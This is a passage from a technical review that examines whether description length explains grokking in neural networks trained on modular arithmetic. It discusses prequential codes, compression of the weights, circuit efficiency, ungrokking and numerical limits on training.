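Surplus description length equals excess description length in every row because each final network predicts new labels as well as possible. If the network for correct sums had stopped at a test loss of 1 bit, its excess description length would be 2,554 bits below its surplus description length. Surplus description length is easy to calculate for arithmetic, but it depends on the best achievable loss, which nobody knows for most real data.

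In one of their toy models, Donoway and colleagues prove that for random labels, the expected excess description length is zero if the network keeps guessing evenly on new inputs. Real networks that memorize tend to be overconfident, which raises their test loss. If the test loss in the first row were 10 bits, the same prequential length would give an excess description length of about −8,100 bits. Yang and colleagues found that regret was also negative in three networks that fitted their training labels very badly. They prove that average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under a certain code, but only under a condition that can fail when a network underfits or memorizes strongly.

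A network can learn structure that helps on new examples without learning a rule. For example, suppose 100 fixed questions with arbitrary answers from 0 to 112 come up at random in both training and testing. After 100 draws, a network that stores every answer has seen about 63 questions. Its regret is about 430 bits, but its excess description length is only about 180 bits because the other 37 questions still come up in the test. With more draws, both measures approach 682 bits, the number of bits needed to store all 100 answers. Donoway and colleagues analyse a model of this kind and stress that excess description length measures how much predictions improve, whatever the mechanism.

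The 4,100 bits for addition are also not the length of the shortest program, since the rule and the matching of symbols to numbers took only 772 bits in Python. A prequential code includes extra bits for whatever the network fails to work out from the examples it has already seen, so a learner better suited to arithmetic would give a shorter code for the same rule.

This estimate can be circular. If networks learn a rule abruptly after m examples, the rule's prequential length is m log₂ V bits, and its crossover point with a lookup table is m examples by construction. That crossover point can't be evidence that code length determines when networks switch to the rule on the same data. Marty and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring each solution separately, on data where they shuffle every feature except the one that the solution uses.

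### How much one label can reveal

In another toy model by Donoway and colleagues, a learner starts with m equally likely rules, and a single example eliminates all but one. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits, but Donoway and colleagues count the example as adding only log₂ k bits to the code, where k is the number of possible labels. On this account, a yes-or-no label takes at most one bit to send but can remove many bits of uncertainty.

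For the ideal Bayesian learner in the model, however, the two amounts are equal. If only one of m equally likely rules predicts the observed label, the learner gave that label a probability of 1/m, so sending it takes log₂ m bits. Donoway and colleagues get log₂ k by also assuming that the same number of rules predicts each label, which is compatible with a single surviving rule only if m = k. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no", a "yes" takes 3 bits to send and removes 3 bits of uncertainty, while a "no" takes 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules. One yes-or-no label can therefore reveal more than one bit, but not on average. In this example, the average is 0.54 bits.

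A few bits can improve many predictions. Suppose every label is x + c modulo 113, where c is fixed but unknown. The first label takes 6.82 bits to encode and reveals c, so the remaining labels take none. The excess description length is 6.82 bits whether 10 or 10,000 labels follow.

### How long to train the intermediate networks

A prequential code length depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Donoway and colleagues see this as an advantage because procedures differ in how efficiently they learn. But it also makes comparisons harder, because a long code can mean either that the data have little structure or that the intermediate networks trained badly.

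Blier and Ollivier found that large networks overfitted the first small blocks and predicted the next labels worse than uniform guessing. On CIFAR-10, their best network beat uniform guessing on new labels after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images to make up for its poor early predictions. They then let Alice choose the best stopping point for each block, from up to ten passes through the data, and tell Bob her choice. This cut the code from 45,300 to 34,900 bits with the same architecture and images.

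The choice of stopping point matters even more when generalization is delayed. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and found that the time to generalize is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, so a network with half as many examples needs about four times as long. In a prequential code, the early networks have the fewest examples, so they need the longest training to generalize.

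Suppose Alice and Bob train every network for the same number of steps, which is enough to generalize only from 1,200 examples or more. The prequential length for addition is then at least 8,200 bits, and could well be more, because networks that have memorized a small block often give confident wrong answers on the next one. If Kataria's relation holds for these networks, training each of them four times as long would let them generalize from 600 examples and shorten the code to 4,100 bits, with no change in the data or the rule.

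Donoway and colleagues avoid separate training runs by having Alice send each label just before the network first trains on it, during a single pass through the data. Later passes affect only the final loss. A network that groks addition learns little about the rule in its first pass, so its prequential length would stay at around 17,400 bits for the rest of training. Its regret would also be about 17,400 bits before and after it switched to the rule, because the training loss is near zero at both times. Its excess description length would rise from zero or below to about 17,400 bits, but only because the test loss falls. Neither the regret nor the excess description length could show the network's code getting shorter, so testing for that during a single grokking run requires measuring the weights.

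## Code length before, during and after grokking

A change in code length during grokking can appear in a network's weights or in the function they compute. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) examined the function by estimating how many different linear mappings a network uses. They found that this number decreased between memorization and generalization.

### The linear mapping number

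Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a single linear mapping within each, so the number of regions is a natural measure of how complicated its function is. Smooth units don't create sharp regions. Liu and colleagues therefore defined an estimate that works for any network:

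1. Choose two inputs, i and j, and move from one to the other along a straight line, stopping at 21 evenly spaced points.
2. For each output of the network, compute r², the squared correlation between the output and the position on the line. The average over all outputs is the linear connectivity Lᵢⱼ. It equals 1 if every output changes at a constant rate and 0 if every output traces a symmetric arch.
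3. Repeat this for every pair of N inputs to fill an N × N matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
4. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues, take their absolute values and divide them by their sum. The results, q₁, …, q_N, add up to 1 like probabilities.

The linear mapping number is 2^S, where S is the entropy

S = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

If the inputs fall into c groups of equal size, with perfect connectivity within each group and none between groups, then c of the q's equal 1/c, the others are zero, and the linear mapping number is c. A purely linear network always has a linear mapping number of 1, regardless of how many layers it has or how large its weights are.

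Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 80% of the possible inputs for each of three tasks. The first was addition modulo 31. The second was composition in the group S₄, which combines two rearrangements of four objects into one. The third was XOR on five-digit binary numbers, which compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy did. For addition, this period lasted from about step 200 to step 7,600. During this period, the test loss was nearly linear in the linear mapping number, but the relation between test loss and the size of the weights was complicated. The untrained network was nearly linear, so the number must have risen during memorization before it fell. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025),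 the function becomes more complex near the training examples as the network fits them, and this complexity later moves away, leaving the function smoother near those examples.

After the XOR network had generalized, its linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20 and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was moving between two rules. For each of the five digits, it can treat the four possible pairs of bits separately, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 mappings, or treat (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which takes 5 × 3 = 15. They didn't check this by examining the weights. If they are right, the network temporarily adopted the longer rule when its test accuracy was already perfect, so training doesn't always move towards the simpler function.

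The result also depends on where in the network one measures. The gradual change appeared only in the mappings from the first hidden layer to the output. When Liu and colleagues started from the symbol layer or the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorization.

The linear mapping number is only a proxy for code length because it leaves out the bits needed to write down each mapping and to specify which inputs use it. In the addition network, one linear mapping from the 100 units of the first hidden layer to the 31 outputs contains 3,100 numbers, while listing the roughly 769 training labels takes about 3,800 bits. A single mapping therefore takes more bits than listing the labels unless each of its numbers can be encoded in about 1.2 bits or fewer.

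### Compressed weights during training

DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of the weights themselves by coarse-graining them. They adapted the idea from a 2014 simulation of two liquids mixing by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who compressed a blurred picture of the liquids and saw the file size rise and then fall. The amount of blurring was arbitrary in that simulation, but with a neural network, one can use the training loss to test how much detail can be removed.

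The experiments covered four operations modulo 113. One-layer transformers learned addition and multiplication from 20% of the pairs, and two-layer transformers learned subtraction and division from 30%. DeMoss and colleagues ran each task with six random seeds and compared three ways of training: without regularization, with weight decay, and with a combination of weight decay, noisy weights and a penalty on the rank of the weight matrices. They coarse-grained and compressed the networks throughout training, with a loss tolerance of 1.

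In all four tasks, the files of networks trained with the combined method grew during memorization and shrank as test accuracy rose. The unregularized networks' files stayed large after memorization, and those networks never generalized.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The unregularized networks differ from the others in training as well as in whether they generalized, and weight decay or noise might make a file smaller even if the network never found the rule. The combined method also penalizes high rank, and low rank is one of the two properties that the compression procedure exploits, so some of the fall could come from training the networks to suit that procedure. Runs with weight decay alone avoid this second problem, but for addition and subtraction their rise and fall appear only when the procedure reduces rank in addition to rounding.

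The finding depends on removing detail, since the change hardly shows up with bzip2 alone, but it does not depend on the particular tolerance. When DeMoss and colleagues allowed a larger change in loss, the files became smaller, but their size still rose and then fell during training at the tolerances tested. A network therefore has no single compressed size. For the fully trained networks, file size was roughly linear in the logarithm of the tolerance, so each doubling of the tolerance removed about the same number of bits.

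### Compressed networks and the list of labels

Under the MDL account, the network that uses the rule should also give a shorter total message than a lookup table that lists the training labels. As a rough test, the estimates below divide the raw size of the weights, excluding the layers that handle the symbols, by the reported compression ratios of 30 and 40.

| Tasks | Training labels | List of labels, bits | Weights | Compressed network, bits |
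|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | 2,554 | 17,400 | 197,000 | 160,000 to 210,000 |
| Subtraction, division | 3,831 | 26,100 | 393,000 | 310,000 to 420,000 |

The networks take 9 to 16 times as many bits as the list, and more than even the 87,100-bit list of all 12,769 answers. These estimates probably describe the networks when they are most compressible, because the plain file stays nearly constant in size while the coarse-grained file is larger at the peak.

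Under this code, Alice's shortest message is a lookup table of the labels, without a network, both when the network has memorized the labels and after it has learned to add. DeMoss and colleagues report that their combined training method gave the shortest total description lengths, but that result compares trained networks with each other. To give a shorter message than the lookup table, a one-layer network would have to compress to less than 0.09 bits per weight, and the estimates above correspond to about 0.8 to 1.1.

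A second calculation in the same work links the file size to test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the network and n is the number of training examples. Any upper bound on K can take its place. A guarantee that the error rate is below some number greater than 1 is vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%. DeMoss and colleagues found that all of their bounds were vacuous, though their own training method came closest to a useful one.

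The evidence that these networks are larger than the lookup table comes from their estimated file sizes, because a network can be smaller than the table and still have a vacuous bound. Even with no training errors, the formula gives a value below 1 only if K is less than about 2n, or two bits per training example, while the table takes 6.82 bits per example. A one-layer addition network of 10,000 bits would therefore have a vacuous bound, even though it would give a much shorter message than the table's 17,400 bits.

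### What an upper bound leaves open

A compressed file gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest code, so these estimates don't refute the MDL account. DeMoss and colleagues write that they did not try to find the tightest bounds. Yang and colleagues point out that two-part codes are generally longer than other codes designed for a whole family of models.

A better code might shorten the network's description by storing only the strongest components of each weight matrix. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained other one-layer transformers with the same internal dimensions on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. After grokking, the strongest 8 to 13 rank-one components of a weight matrix were enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy. Storing these components for the four main matrices outside the attention layer takes about 18,000 numbers,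 while listing the training labels takes about 18,600 bits. Rank reduction could therefore make the network's description shorter than the list only if each number took about one bit, even before counting the attention layer. The real requirement may be stricter, since Mehendale and Chopra reduced one matrix at a time.

But the numbers follow a pattern that rank reduction and bzip2 don't use. The matrix that turns each of the 97 symbols into a vector consists mostly of waves at about four frequencies. Half of its description is eight columns with an entry for each symbol, or 776 numbers. If Bob knows that the columns are waves, Alice only has to tell him which four of the 48 possible frequencies they use, which takes about 22 bits. This is an approximation, because the four frequencies hold about 90% of the matrix's strength and the other half of the description still needs ordinary numbers.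 Even so, a code that describes waves could be far shorter than any of the files DeMoss and colleagues produced.

Their files also cannot confirm the account, because a file's size is only a loose upper bound on the length of the shortest code. The shortest code for a 180,000-bit file could be 5,000 bits, which is shorter than the table, or 150,000 bits, which is longer. If it is longer, something other than code length must explain why training found the network's version of the rule.

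A fall in file size is weaker evidence than a file smaller than the table. File size is the length of the shortest code plus the excess that the compressor fails to remove. If a file shrinks from 400,000 bits to 200,000, the shortest code may have become shorter, or the weights may have taken a form that the compressor handles better. If a network compressed to less than the table, the excess would not matter, because the shortest code would be smaller still. Such a result would also be unlikely to occur by luck, because a code fixed in advance hardly ever saves many bits on labels without a pattern.

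The switch to a rule can also save only a limited number of bits. Suppose Bob has Alice's training program, including the random seed. Alice can send him the 2,554 labels in 17,400 bits and name a training step in fewer than 20 more. Bob can then repeat the training to get exactly the network Alice had at that step, whether it had memorized the labels or learned to add. Under this code, the memorizing network takes only about 17,400 bits, so replacing it with a rule can't save more than that. A 180,000-bit file exceeds this limit if it shrinks by just over a tenth. Most of any greater fall must be excess that the compressor could remove from the later network but not from the earlier one, rather than bits that stored the training answers.

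The fall in code length still reflects a real change in the weights, which become more regular in a way that two simple operations can detect. It supports the claim that networks become more compressible when they generalize, but it doesn't measure how many bits the rule saves compared with memorization.

### Later measurements

Two studies from 2026 found a similar fall using a different kind of estimate. Both divide the weights into small blocks and look up each block's complexity in a table. The tables come from running very many tiny programs and counting how often each block appears as output. A block with output frequency f gets about −log₂ f bits, and if it occurs n times in the weights, the repeats add only log₂ n bits.

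Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, applied this method to a 48-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They first sorted each layer's weights into four bins holding equal numbers of weights. Shrinking every weight in a layer by the same factor doesn't change which bin each weight falls in, so such shrinkage from weight decay can't by itself lower the estimate. Complexity stayed high during memorization (about steps 100 to 1,000), dropped sharply over the next 9,000 steps, and settled at its lowest value by step 100,000. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the earlier rise that DeMoss and colleagues found.

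Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, rounded each weight to 8 bits, estimated the complexity of each bit position separately, and divided the total by the value for random weights. In a network learning an arithmetic task modulo 97, training error reached zero within a few passes through the data, while validation loss (loss on held-out examples) took about 1,000 passes to reach zero. The measured complexity stayed high while validation loss was high, then decreased once that loss reached zero and kept decreasing afterwards.

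In other experiments on photographs of clothing, this measure fell as networks received more training images and became more accurate. Neither plain gzip compression nor a version of the block method that kept one digit per weight tracked the improvement. This supports what DeMoss and colleagues observed, that compressing the raw file does not reveal the change. Only the leading digits of trained weights showed much structure, while the last ones looked random.

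Neither block measure provides the missing comparison with the list of labels. Zhang and colleagues don't require the binned weights to keep the network's training loss low, so their estimate may describe a network that no longer works. Their transformer also has about 1.5 billion weights, while a list of all 9,409 answers modulo 97 takes about 62,100 bits, or one bit for every 24,000 weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues show that the block method also becomes less sensitive on networks this large. Once nearly every possible block has appeared, additional weights change only the block counts, and the total includes only the logarithm of each count.

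Mehendale and Chopra studied the timing more closely by tracking effective rank, which DeMoss and colleagues had also seen fall when regularized networks generalized. Effective rank is the same calculation as the linear mapping number, applied to the strengths of a matrix's pieces. A matrix with k equally strong pieces has effective rank k. It doesn't account for rounding or give a number of bits.

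Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers with strong weight decay, and 29 grokked. All 29 memorized the training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of one large matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The rank began to fall earlier than this, but in 28 of the 29 networks it did so only after test accuracy had reached 10%.

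These experiments also include networks that memorized under weight decay without generalizing, the comparison missing from the work of DeMoss and colleagues. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of the same matrix fell by 15% to 23% in seven such networks and by about 60% in those that grokked. Weight decay alone therefore accounts for only a minor part of the fall, although six of the seven networks had weaker weight decay than the networks that grokked.

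Whether a network simplifies early or late in grokking depends on the measure. Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many pieces of each matrix a network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. In the transformers, this count fell from between 27 and 53 to between 8 and 13. For three of the four matrices, half of the fall had happened by the time test accuracy was about 60%, when the network was also removing its memorized answers. Liu and colleagues' linear mapping number fell throughout the period before generalization, while Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' measure fell at the end of that period. These experiments used different networks and tasks, so they can't establish a single order of events, but a late fall in one measure doesn't show that every kind of simplification comes late.

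Generalization can also happen without a fall in rank. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer on the same addition task. Its effective rank was 115.7 shortly before it reached 95% test accuracy and 115.9 at about that point, and began to fall about 6,000 steps later. With stronger weight decay, the network generalized at nearly the same time, and its effective rank then fell by only 0.5%, but its hidden units had become regular waves. A compressor that relies on low rank could miss this change, while a code for waves might detect it.

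If low rank caused grokking, limiting the rank from the start should make networks generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this in the transformer by writing one matrix as a product of two narrower ones, and compared these networks with ones that used a product without the rank limit. Limiting a large matrix to rank 32, 24 or 16 left room for the 13 pieces that the finished network needs, but never shortened the average time to generalization. Limiting the rank of the symbol matrix prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that the compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their test applies only to low rank, which is just one way for a network to have a short code.

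A network's compressibility depends on how it was trained as well as on whether it generalizes. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grokked modular addition with others that learned it without the long delay. It measures compressibility by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero and averaging the remaining accuracy over all amounts of deletion. Networks that learned without grokking could be more compressible than those that grokked, and compressibility rose briefly during grokking before falling back.

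## Why training would shorten the code

Gradient training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss leaves out L(model), so once the network fits its training set, the loss barely favors a short model over a long one. If training does shorten the code, some other part of the procedure must be reducing L(model).

### Range, precision and rank

DeMoss and colleagues use a simple formula for the information that one weight can hold. If a positive weight can be no larger than λ, and differences smaller than δ don't matter, the weight has λ/δ distinguishable values and can hold

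I = log₂(λ/δ) bits.

Specifying a value to a precision of 0.01 within a range of 1 takes 6.6 bits. Halving the range or making the precision twice as coarse each removes one bit.

Weight decay limits the range of the weights by shrinking each one slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps increasing its magnitude. In the simplest code of Hinton and van Camp, which sends all weights at one fixed precision, the weight decay penalty is exactly the model term. A weight one standard deviation from zero takes 0.72 bits more than a weight of zero, and a weight two standard deviations away takes 2.9 bits more. But weight decay does not limit precision, so a network can still store information in the fine digits of small weights. DeMoss and colleagues report that this happened in their experiments.

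Adding noise to the weights limits their useful precision. DeMoss and colleagues added random noise to every weight each time the network computed its outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for subtraction and division. Digits finer than the noise change on every pass, so the network can't use them.

A spectral-entropy penalty limits effective rank. If sᵢ is the strength of a weight matrix's i-th piece as a fraction of the total, the penalty is proportional to

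H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ,

and e^H is the effective rank. Lowering H concentrates the matrix in a few strong pieces, which take fewer numbers to write down. All three methods penalize a property that long codes tend to have, without counting the bits of any message.

### Circuit efficiency

The best-developed argument that such a stand-in can favour a rule over memorization concerns weight decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs. One memorizes the training answers and the other computes a rule. Both produce logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. The argument has five steps:

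1. Suppose the network already gives the correct answer the highest logit on every training example. Scaling up all the logits makes it more confident, which lowers the loss further. Larger logits generally require larger weights.
2. Weight decay pulls the weights back. If P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, training minimizes the loss plus αP²/2, where α is the strength of the decay. It settles where the two forces balance.
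3. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits from a smaller norm. When both circuits give the right answers, the network can lower the total by weakening the less efficient circuit and strengthening the other.
4. A rule that already answers a new training example correctly doesn't have to change. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new example, so the norm it needs for a given logit grows with the dataset.
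5. Memorization is more efficient for a handful of examples, and the rule is more efficient for a large number. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

This comparison has the same form as the one between a lookup table and a rule, but uses norm instead of bits. The critical dataset size should not depend on the weight decay strength α, because α multiplies the norm penalty on both circuits.

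Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize, because efficiency alone doesn't explain why the rule arrives late. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct everywhere and one confidently wrong on the test inputs. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. When the correct table had half the norm of the other and learned more slowly, test loss fell long after training loss, but when it had twice the norm, test loss never fell. When the correct table had the smaller norm and both tables learned equally fast, the delay disappeared. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them, because Varma and colleagues built them in.

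### Tests near the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested the argument on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorization. To isolate the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the waves that the addition rule uses. The norm rose with the number of examples among memorizing networks with equally large logits, but stayed flat among networks using the rule. However, the norm varied considerably between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

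The next test reversed grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. The results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the argument predicts. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the other arithmetic and symmetric-group tasks they tried, and for most of these the threshold subset size again didn't depend on the strength of the decay.

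Ungrokking is stronger evidence than grokking that training shortens the code. If networks memorized only because a rule takes longer to find, we would not expect a network that already had the rule to give it up when trained further on a subset of its data. The network already answered every example in the subset correctly, so it had nothing new to learn. The only change was that the dataset had become small enough to memorize in few bits.

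Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks from random starts at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six networks clearly ended up generalizing only partially, well after they had memorized the training set. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had found a more efficient version of the rule. Their theory allows mixtures but doesn't require them, so the six runs support it less strongly than the reversals do.

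The threshold also depends on where training starts. Some networks that began with the rule kept a test accuracy of about 70% on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that began from random weights reached this level with about 2,000. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network develops.

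Nothing in the argument guarantees that the crossing in norm and the crossover point in bits occur at the same amount of data. If they did, the formula n* = K / log₂ V would give the network's rule a length of 5,500 to 6,800 bits in the first case and about 13,600 in the second. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of the estimated size of DeMoss and colleagues' compressed addition networks.

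### Where norm and code length differ

Like code length, the norm grows with the number of stored answers when a network memorizes and stays flat when it uses a rule. But when a network becomes more confident, its norm can grow without lengthening the code. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies every logit by eight and leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. The norm doubles, but if Alice also doubles the spacing at which she rounds the weights, the ratio λ/δ stays the same and she sends the same number of bits.

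Small weights can also take many bits. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, which has a short code. The weight 0.02234 is smaller, but it is 1,117/50,000, which takes more bits. In principle, a network could hold an entire text in the digits of one small weight, and weight decay would hardly penalize it.

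Some short rules have large norms. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with two other penalties on networks that learned addition modulo 97. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favours networks with many weights near zero. The nuclear-norm penalty adds up each weight matrix's singular values and favours low rank. Both also produced grokking. Under the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights rose while the networks generalized.

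They also studied a linear problem in which the correct solution has only a few nonzero entries and there are too few data to determine it by fitting alone. In a one-layer model, the L1 penalty led to the correct solution after a delay, but weight decay never did. A penalty can therefore stand in for the model term only if it favours the kind of simplicity the rule has.

This work also offers an explanation of the delay, which a crossover in code length can't provide when the training set stays the same. Notsawo and colleagues prove, under a condition on the loss near the starting weights, that training with a weak penalty has two phases. The loss dominates first, and the weights settle on a nearby solution that fits the data. The penalty then slowly moves them towards the solution it favours, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). If the favoured solution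 generalizes, a penalty one tenth as strong makes the delay about ten times as long. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence for weight decay, in which a network fits the data and then its norm falls.

### Training on the code length itself

Researchers have also counted bits directly instead of using stand-ins. The simplest case is a Hopfield network, a memory that stores patterns and returns the one an input resembles. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023) used a bit count to decide how many patterns such a network should store. The data were noisy copies of digits drawn on a 9 × 9 grid. With enough room, an ordinary Hopfield network stored nearly every noisy copy separately.

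Under their simplest code, storing a black-and-white pattern takes 81 bits, one for each pixel. To describe a noisy copy, Alice names the closest stored pattern and lists the pixels that differ, at 7 bits each. Suppose there are 30 copies of one digit, each with five wrong pixels. Storing the clean digit and listing the differences takes 81 + 30 × 35 = 1,131 bits. Storing all 30 copies takes 2,430 bits, plus the bits needed to name the pattern for each copy. Storing a copy separately saves bits only if it has at least 12 wrong pixels.

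A random search that minimized the total found the correct number of digits in most cases, and the stored patterns closely resembled the clean digits. The search did worse when there were many very noisy copies, some of which looked more like a different digit. With only one copy of a digit, this code gives no reason to store anything but the copy itself.

Two years later, Abudy and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for networks that predict the next symbol in a string. They used six artificial languages, including matched parentheses (Dyck-1), matched parentheses and brackets (Dyck-2), nested sums and a small fragment of English. For each language, they had a network whose predictions matched the true probabilities. They then evolved populations that included this network for up to 25,000 generations under one of four objectives: the loss plus the network's code length, the loss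 plus an L1 penalty, the loss plus an L2 penalty (the one behind weight decay), or the loss alone with a generous limit on code length.

The table below gives the size of the starting network and of the one selected under MDL. The last four columns show how far each selected network's test loss was above the best possible value.

| Language | Starting network, bits | MDL network, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | Loss alone |
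|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

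MDL gave the lowest test loss in every language and found shorter networks for the three languages whose starting networks were largest. The other objectives usually selected networks that fitted chance patterns in the training strings. Most of these networks gave zero probability to some correct symbol, which would make the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with a tiny probability. MDL still did best overall when the evolutionary search could change only the network's weights, although the differences were then often small.

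The experiment shows that an MDL objective keeps a good solution already in the population, but not that a search would find it from scratch. The evolutionary runs took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores even for these tiny networks. Gradient training can't use this objective because the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction doesn't change smoothly with the weight.

When gradient training moved networks away from a perfect solution, it also made them much longer under this code. For strings of equal numbers of a's and b's, training without a penalty increased the code for the weights from 274 to 5,524 bits, but the test loss was only 0.2% above the best possible value. Gradient steps turn simple fractions into long decimals, and this code encodes every digit, so most of the increase may be noise that coarse-graining would remove rather than memorized strings. Training with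 L1 and L2 penalties raised the test loss more, to as much as 5% above the best possible value, but Abudy and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty.

### The gap between the shortest and the reachable solution

Shaw and colleagues made description length smooth enough for gradient training. Their code is designed for weights that cluster around a few shared values within each group, and training adjusts these values. A weight close to one of them takes few bits to encode. The number of bits also depends on how much noise the weight can tolerate, as in the bits-back argument.

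The task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers trained in the ordinary way often learn it for short strings but fail on longer ones. Shaw and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on description length. They started the description-length training either from random weights or from weights compiled from a short program.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model, bits | Training labels, bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
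|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks answered every training string correctly. The network that generalized had by far the shortest code, so the objective ranked the solutions properly. But training from random weights ended with a code more than 3,000 times as long. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. In that network, the distribution that Alice and Bob expect had collapsed into one broad cluster, while the better solution used several narrow ones. They suggest this collapse is one likely reason for the failure.

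An optimizer can miss a short solution even when it directly optimizes description length, and weight decay, which tracks description length only loosely, is no more certain to find one. The MDL account must be based on comparing the solutions that training can reach, and their code lengths may be far from the minimum.

### Grokking without regularization

A more serious problem for the stand-ins is that networks sometimes grok without any of them. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network generalized late, and its norm rose during training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same combination in other modular arithmetic experiments.

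Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by how much a network changes its features, the quantities it computes from the input. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay the same, and the network only learns how to combine them, which can be enough to fit the training set. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Suppose the target is the square of one hidden combination of d inputs. A network that keeps its initial features needs on the order of d² examples to generalize, while one that learns new features needs on the order of d. If the number of examples falls between the two, a network that starts lazy fits the examples first and generalizes only when its features change.

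The scale of a network's output controls how lazy the network is. When Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by a large factor, small changes in the weights were enough to fit the labels, and the delay grew. A small factor removed the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Changing the factor doesn't alter the training labels or the rule behind them, so the length of the delay must depend on something besides code length.

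Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found another reason why weight decay seems necessary. After a network has fitted its training set, most of each gradient step scales up the logits. To convert logits into probabilities, the computer adds up their exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2⁻²³ to 1 gives 1. Once the correct logit is about 16 higher than the others, the computer therefore rounds the probability of the correct answer to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

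They tested this explanation with several changes to training, all without weight decay:

- More precise arithmetic delayed the collapse, and test accuracy rose further before learning stopped. Less precise arithmetic had the opposite effect.
- A replacement for the exponential that grows only linearly let networks grok addition modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs. Their norm increased substantially as they did so.
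- An optimizer that removed the part of each step pointing along the current weights led to quick generalization, without the usual period of memorization. One version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.
- Giving each number a random code of 14 binary digits, in place of a separate input for each number, made the training set harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

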